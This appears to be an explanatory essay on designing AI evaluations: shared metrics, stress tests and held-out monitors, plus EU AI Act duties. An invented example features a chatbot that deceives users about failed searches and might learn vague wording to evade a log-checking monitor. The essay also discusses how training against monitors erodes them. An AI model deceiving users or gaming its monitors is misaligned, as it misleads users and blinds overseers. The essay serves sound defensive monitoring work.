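A developer can use shared metrics to check its forecasts, stress tests to block dangerous releases, and held-out monitors to look for failures that the other two miss. The main difficulty is that when a held-out monitor reveals a failure, the developer has to fix it, and the fix pushes later models towards a better score on that monitor. EU law requires both testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but does not specify how the two should relate.

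### Three sets of measurements

| | Shared metrics | Gate-only stress tests | Held-out monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast failure rates, check the forecasts and watch for drift | Measure behaviour in rare or dangerous situations | Find failures that the other measurements miss |
| Who sees the results | Everyone who works on the model | Safety staff and release managers see everything, and engineers see totals for each type of failure | A monitoring team outside model development, and an executive who can halt the product |
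| How often | For every candidate, then weekly after release | Before every release or major update | Soon after release, then on a fixed schedule, such as monthly |
| What a bad reading triggers | An investigation if the rate is outside its usual variation, and a rollback above a set limit | No release | A written procedure to confirm the failure, limit the harm and decide what to tell engineers |

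Shared metrics need the least secrecy, so engineers can read the failures as long as nobody uses the grader's verdicts as a training reward. A developer can draw some shared metrics from its older tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that once an agent passes nearly all of a set of difficult tasks, the set should "graduate" into a suite that the team runs continuously to catch drift.

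Stress tests have no useful counterpart in live traffic, because the situations they test are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. A stress test's failure rate applies only when such a situation arises, so the developer has to weight it by how often that happens.

Suppose one conversation in a million gives a coding agent the chance to delete a customer's backups, and the agent does so in 5% of stress tests. If it behaves the same way in use, the developer should expect about one such failure in 20 million conversations. Confirming that rate by random sampling would be too expensive, but the 5% failure rate in stress tests may be reason enough to block the release. The stress tests also need cases where the cautious response would be wrong. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimisation. For example, an agent tested only on whether it searches the web when it should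 may end up searching for almost everything.

Held-out monitors need the strictest access rules. When a reading is good, model developers should learn only that there was no alarm, much as the reusable holdout reveals little when training and holdout results agree. A fixed schedule for readings prevents teams from requesting one after every change and tuning the model to the results. The exception is severe incidents, which the monitoring team should report at once.

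The developer should also decide in advance how it will respond to each bad reading. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what to do when monitoring detects an anomaly. Others wanted thresholds that would prompt a review or a correction. Without such thresholds, a team under pressure to keep a product running can always find a reason to wait for more data.

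### An invented release

In this invented example, a company runs its shared deception grader on 1 million simulated turns before releasing a chatbot, where a turn is one reply by the model. The grader flags 100 turns, so the company forecasts 10 flags per 100,000 turns after release. The same grader then flags 110 of 1 million real turns, or 11 per 100,000, so the forecast looks excellent.

A month later, the monitoring team runs a held-out audit. A program takes 200,000 random turns and compares what the chatbot told users about its searches and files with the logs of its tool calls. It finds 400 mismatches. People read all of them and judge 80 to be deceptive, a rate of 40 per 100,000 turns.

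The gap between 11 and 40 could come from sampling error, a difference in definition, drift or a blind spot in the shared grader. Sampling error is the easiest to check. If the true rate were 11, the audit would have found about 22 deceptive turns, with a standard deviation of about 4.7. It found 80, far too many to attribute to chance. But deceptive turns may cluster, because a chatbot that lies about a search may repeat the lie later in the conversation. If they always came in groups of four, the 80 turns would represent only 20 independent cases, and the 95% range for the audit's rate would widen from roughly 32–50 to roughly 22–58, which still excludes 11.

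The team next runs the shared grader on the audit's 200,000 turns, so that both measurements cover the same conversations. The grader flags 22 turns, of which 4 are false alarms and 18 are among the 80 that the auditors consider deceptive. It passes the other 62.

To check whether the definitions differ, the team mixes those 62 turns with ordinary ones and gives them to new reviewers, who apply the shared metric's written definition without seeing earlier verdicts. The reviewers judge 50 of the 62 to be deceptive. In the other 12, the chatbot failed to mention that a search had gone wrong, which only the audit's definition counts as deception.

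| Deceptive turns found by the audit | Number | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the shared grader | 18 | 9 |
| Missed, although they fit the shared definition | 50 | 25 |
| Deceptive only under the audit's definition | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 40 |

Most of the gap comes from deception that the grader missed. It missed 50 of the 68 turns that fit the shared definition, or 74%. The forecast and the later reading agreed because the grader missed about the same share of deception both times.

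The team can test for drift by running the audit on 200,000 stored replies from the pre-release simulation. The audit finds 76 deceptive turns, or 38 per 100,000, so the chatbot was already deceiving users this often at launch. If the audit had found only 10 per 100,000, something would have changed after release, such as users' requests or the product's software. The grader would still have had a blind spot, because the deception rate it reported barely changed while the actual rate nearly quadrupled. Drift and blind spots can therefore occur together.

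The audit may also be wrong. Anthropic suggests that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a good test case. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher found faults in the grading and tasks, and the model received a less restrictive setup. Before acting on a surprising result, the invented company should have a second person judge the 80 turns. If that person confirmed only half, the rate would be 20 per 100,000, still almost twice the shared metric's reading.

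### Acting on the result without ruining the monitor

The company now knows that its chatbot deceives users about four times as often as it thought. It cannot ignore this to protect its monitor, but if it trains the next model until the audit goes well, the audit will become a training target. Apollo Research warns that even a series of sensible responses to warning signs during training can add up to an optimisation process. For instance, if a developer keeps responding to worrying signs in a model's written reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning, the result becomes hard to distinguish from training against the reasoning directly.

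**Rollback without retraining** puts the least pressure on the monitor because the company restores its previous model without using the audit to change any model's behaviour. Choosing between two finished models is only mild selection, unless the company keeps training successors until one passes the audit. The company should audit the old model first, since it may be just as deceptive. If the old model's rate is 12 per 100,000, rollback would prevent about 70% of the deception. But rollback leaves the cause in place, so the next model may have the same fault, and users lose the new model's improvements.

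The company has to **fix the cause** of the deceptive turns if it wants to keep improving its chatbot. Engineers need examples to find the cause, so the monitoring team could give them 20 of the 80 deceptive turns and keep the other 60 sealed. If the engineers find a training task that rewarded complete-looking answers even when a search had failed, they can change it to reward an honest report of the failure. This trains the chatbot against the audit less directly than penalising every mismatch with the logs would.

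The monitoring team then audits 200,000 fresh turns and finds 24 deceptive ones, or 12 per 100,000. Fresh turns can show that the chatbot has not just learned the 20 examples, but not that it has become honest, because it may have learned to write "I looked into this", which is too vague to check against a log. The team therefore needs a second held-out measure. It could have people read 1,000 turns that follow a failed tool call, where deception should be much more common, and judge whether each reply misleads the user. If 15% were misleading before the repair and 5% are misleading afterwards, the improvement is probably real. If the figure is still 15%, the chatbot has mostly learned to avoid statements that the program can check.

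**Promoting the monitor to a gate** makes sense once the company understands the failure and expects it to recur. The company adds the log comparison to the shared metrics and refuses to release any model whose simulated rate exceeds, say, 15 per 100,000. Reading the turns after failed tool calls becomes the main held-out monitor, and the team starts building another in reserve. The team should run the old and new monitors on the same model at least once, so that it can tell how much of a later change in the readings comes from the switch.

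The invented company should use all three responses, starting with rollback to protect users while engineers look for the cause. Fresh audits then show whether the repair worked, and promoting the monitor to a release gate helps stop the fault from returning. If the old model is no better, the company could instead restrict the affected tool. The worst choice would be to promote the only held-out monitor before a replacement exists, because the company would have no independent check on the new gate.

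Replacing monitors also has limits, because a new monitor has to rely on different evidence and there may be only a few good ways to detect a given failure. The company should therefore record every change it makes in response to each monitor. Nobody has established how many such changes a company can make before a monitor becomes unreliable, but without a record, nobody can even estimate how much the company has tuned its system to that monitor.

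### Secrecy, known harms, cost and privacy

A company could use a secret metric to hide bad results or change the test after seeing them. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing what each monitor measures, how it samples conversations, its alarm threshold and the date of the next reading, while keeping the test items and the grader's instructions private. Before release, it can also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed test, which is a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has altered it. When the developer retires a monitor, it can publish the items and past results. Outsiders can then examine them, but users still bear the risk in the meantime.

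A stronger moral objection to holding out metrics is that a developer that knows how to detect a harm ought to block releases that cause it. That is right, but the developer can do this and still hold out a monitor, because the same harm can be measured in more than one way. For example, deception should be a reason to block a release, and the gate should include at least one good measure of it. The developer can keep a second, different measure out of the gate to check whether the first still works. If the second measure reveals serious deception, the developer must act, even if this makes the measure less useful as a monitor.

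Cost is an obstacle. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the expense of thorough monitoring, the difficulty of hiring experts, and customers' reluctance to pay for it. But a held-out monitor does not have to examine everything. In the invented audit, people read only the 400 mismatches. At six minutes each, that takes 40 hours, although building the program and connecting it to the logs would cost much more. A small company could limit held-out monitors to the two or three most harmful failures. It could also start with a small set of tests for its gate, since Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures a good start for a new agent.

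Privacy limits monitoring in ways that more money can't fix. Rao and colleagues report that promises to business customers may prevent companies from sharing information, and that even timestamps and details of activity can help someone identify a user. A program that compares claims with logs can run on the developer's own servers and pass on only the mismatches, with names removed. Reviewers will still read some private conversations, so the developer needs permission and strict rules on access. It also has to state which users the sample leaves out. If the invented company excluded all business accounts, the rate of 40 would not be reliable for them.

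### Outside custody and review of training

An outside organisation can hold the sealed tests, run them on schedule and publish the results, so that the developer cannot consult the tests whenever it likes. Normally, either the developer has to trust the organisation with its model, or the organisation has to trust the developer with the test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind is trying to reduce this problem with cryptographically secure environments. If such environments prove reliable, the organisation could test a private model without giving the developer the questions.

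The custodian must also be independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. The letter also calls for each company to have several evaluating organisations, with openness about any disagreement between them.

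*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's separate independence standard, AEF-1, has serious loopholes. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules cannot stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose future access if its report is harsh. These are good reasons to give a custodian little discretion. An organisation that runs a sealed test and publishes the number has fewer chances to please the developer than one that decides which findings are serious. A multi-year contract that the developer cannot cancel over a bad result would also reduce the pressure.

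Custody protects a test but does not reveal how the developer responded to earlier results. For that, Apollo Research proposes that outsiders review training runs as well as finished models. They could do this at three levels:

- In checkpoint tests, they test intermediate versions of the model, which may show a tendency that later training hides.
- In data inspections, they examine the training examples, tasks and reward signals.
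- In process reviews, they read a record of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

The process review is the most relevant to held-out monitors, because it could show how often a developer had adjusted training after a bad reading. It should also be easier to arrange than a data inspection, since the developer can remove trade secrets from the record. Data inspections could start with an old training run, or with the developer running the graders' instructions itself and returning the scores. Apollo expects little delay to releases because reviewers can work while training continues.

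Apollo plans to offer these reviews, so it has an interest in the proposal. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which kinds of repeated correction are acceptable. A reviewer could report that a developer changed its training 40 times in response to one monitor, but could not say whether 40 was too many. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers some early support for examining process as well as results. The researchers tried their own review method on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool, and found specific problems in both settings. They did not try to show that a better process causes better results.

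Companies have begun to give outsiders more access. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need such access because tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

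However, broad access makes it harder to keep monitors held out. An evaluator who works beside engineers and tells them about each problem becomes part of development, and the next model will reflect that advice. A developer should therefore have one group help find and fix problems and a separate group keep the sealed tests.

### What EU law and company guidance require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. *Article 9* of the Act requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which amounts to a release gate. Providers must also use monitoring data to evaluate further risks.

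The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to be consistently accurate, robust and secure throughout its life, and requires the provider to state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. *Article 72* requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance in use, so that the provider can evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements that applied before release.

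A shared metric is the most direct way to satisfy all three articles. If a provider declares that its hiring system is 90% accurate by a certain measure, it can repeat that measure after deployment to check the claim. But none of the articles requires using the same metric at both stages or adding a held-out monitor.

For data used before release, the AI Act distinguishes validation data, which a provider may use to tune a system, from testing data, which provide an "independent evaluation" (the definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its definition of monitoring has no such distinction. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says monitoring is partly meant to help providers improve their systems and how they design them. This is sensible, but it makes providers likely to optimise for the results they monitor. Article 15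 requires providers to control feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, but it covers biased outputs that become new inputs, not developers who train on a monitor's results.

These duties are not yet in full effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed Articles 9 and 15 until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The new timetable does not list Article 72 among the postponed provisions, but it depends on the postponed requirements, so it probably has little practical effect until they apply. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, and could use them to recommend that providers record which monitors they have used in development.

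Compliance tools may overlook this question too. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies 20 ways a system can fall short of the Act's technical requirements. It usefully separates having no suitable metric, having no threshold, testing only in the laboratory and having no live monitoring, but a provider could fix all four with a single shared metric. None of the 20 categories covers a monitor that has lost its value because the provider optimised for it.

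General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under a separate chapter of the Act that has applied since August 2025. The three articles affect them mainly when a company builds one into a high-risk system.

Anthropic advises teams that build agents to use automated tests as the first line of defence before launch, monitor production afterwards for drift and unexpected failures, and have people read samples of conversations every week. It also recommends turning failures from live use into new tests, and lists giving researchers metrics to optimise as a benefit of tests. This is good advice for improving a product, but a team that follows it also needs a rule for keeping some measures out of development. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety practices for the most advanced AI often differ from established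 risk management. Their survey covers planning, analysis, release decisions and safeguards, but leaves monitoring for later work.
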